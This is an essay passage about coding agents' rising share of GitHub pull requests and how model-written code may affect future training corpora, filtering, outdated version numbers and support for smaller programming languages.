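More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). GitHub linked the rise to better models, better agent tools and more work running in the cloud, without naming one main cause (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

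The true share is probably higher, because GitHub counts only agents that it can detect. Those agents opened 110 million requests in September, about six times as many as in March, so they opened about 18 million in March. If that was 17% of the total, about 90 million other requests were opened in March, compared with as many as 165 million in September. People are unlikely to have increased their output that much in six months, so undetected agents probably account for some of the increase.

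The next corpora will therefore contain much more model-written code than The Stack does. A 40% share of pull requests does not mean a 40% share of the corpus, because a corpus like The Stack copies the current state of each project, including years of older code. If it held 100 units of old code and developers added 50 more in a year, with agents writing 40% of the new code, agents would have written 20 of the 150 units, or 13%. GitHub's totals also include private repositories, which a public corpus leaves out. But commits rose to 34.3 billion in the year to September, from 12.9 billion the year before, so new code may outgrow the old faster than in this example.

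Corpus builders will find it hard to remove code written by agents. BigCode dropped files whose opening lines marked them as program-generated, but files written by agents usually have no such marker. GitHub can identify many agents from the pull request, but a collection of files does not preserve that information. A laboratory could keep only code from before agents became common, but it would then lose every library and language feature introduced since.

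Whether to remove agent-written code from training data depends on how well it has been checked. The closest evidence is from Cassano and colleagues, who found that StarCoderBase learned a good deal from its own Racket translations when they kept only those that passed tests, and nothing without that filter. Agent-written code on GitHub falls between these two cases. Many projects run automated tests on each pull request, and a person may review it, but much public code is neither tested nor reviewed.

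Review may also be getting harder, since 87% of agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Types are more clearly useful for checking new code than for explaining the 2025 ranking. A laboratory could run the type checker over new TypeScript code and discard the files that fail, although it would first have to install each project's libraries.

Near-copies are another risk. Removing them improved every model that Kocetkov and colleagues trained, and agents that start many projects from the same template will produce a lot of near-copies. Near-deduplication should catch the most obvious cases, but it cannot detect when many differently worded programs solve a problem in the same way.

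The feedback is easiest to see in version numbers and old function calls. Both agents in the *YUL* study wrote outdated version numbers for GitHub Actions every time, because they relied on memory. When developers publish those files, the old number becomes more common in the code that later models learn from. In the algebra above, *m* is 100% for the old version, and every project in which nobody corrects the agent adds to its majority. Programmers who look up the current version counteract this, as do tools that block old ones.

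For languages, the feedback is probably weaker. An agent working on an existing project nearly always continues in that project's language, so most of its output repeats the current mix of languages. Defaults matter when someone starts a new project, and there the models tend to choose Python and the builders tend to choose TypeScript, both of which already have plenty of code.

### What makers of smaller languages do

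Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, told GitHub that a model's ability in a language is proportional to how much of it the model has seen, and that new languages are "actually disadvantaged". New languages are at a disadvantage, but "proportional" overstates it. Giagnorio and colleagues used a few thousand files and the documentation to raise a model's MoonBit score to about the level of its Racket score. Some code and a good description matter much more for a new language than having as much code as JavaScript.

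Griffiths advises people who build languages and frameworks to plan for AI support from the beginning. Several were already doing so, for example through MoonBit's design, the documentation packaged with Next.js and the completion models for Pharo. José Valim's public case for Elixir is also a response to the loop, since developers who believe models write Elixir badly may never try it.

The easiest measure is a short guide for models. The one that helped GPT-5 so much in Cangjie was only about two thousand tokens long. A language's maintainers could write something similar in days and include it with the compiler, which is far less work than persuading thousands of people to publish code. Error messages deserve the same attention, because an agent reads them after every failed attempt, and a message that includes the correct form shows it the syntax it needs.

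All of this helps only after a developer has picked the language. Someone who asks a model for "a web server" without naming a language will usually get code in a popular one, and the guide to the smaller language goes unread. Maintainers of smaller languages have little influence over that default, which depends on the companies that train the models and build the project templates. They can still attract developers with a library that no other language has, or by doing well a job that the popular languages do badly. Dart entered the TIOBE top 20 for the first time in November 2026, and the report on the index credits Flutter, a framework for mobile apps.
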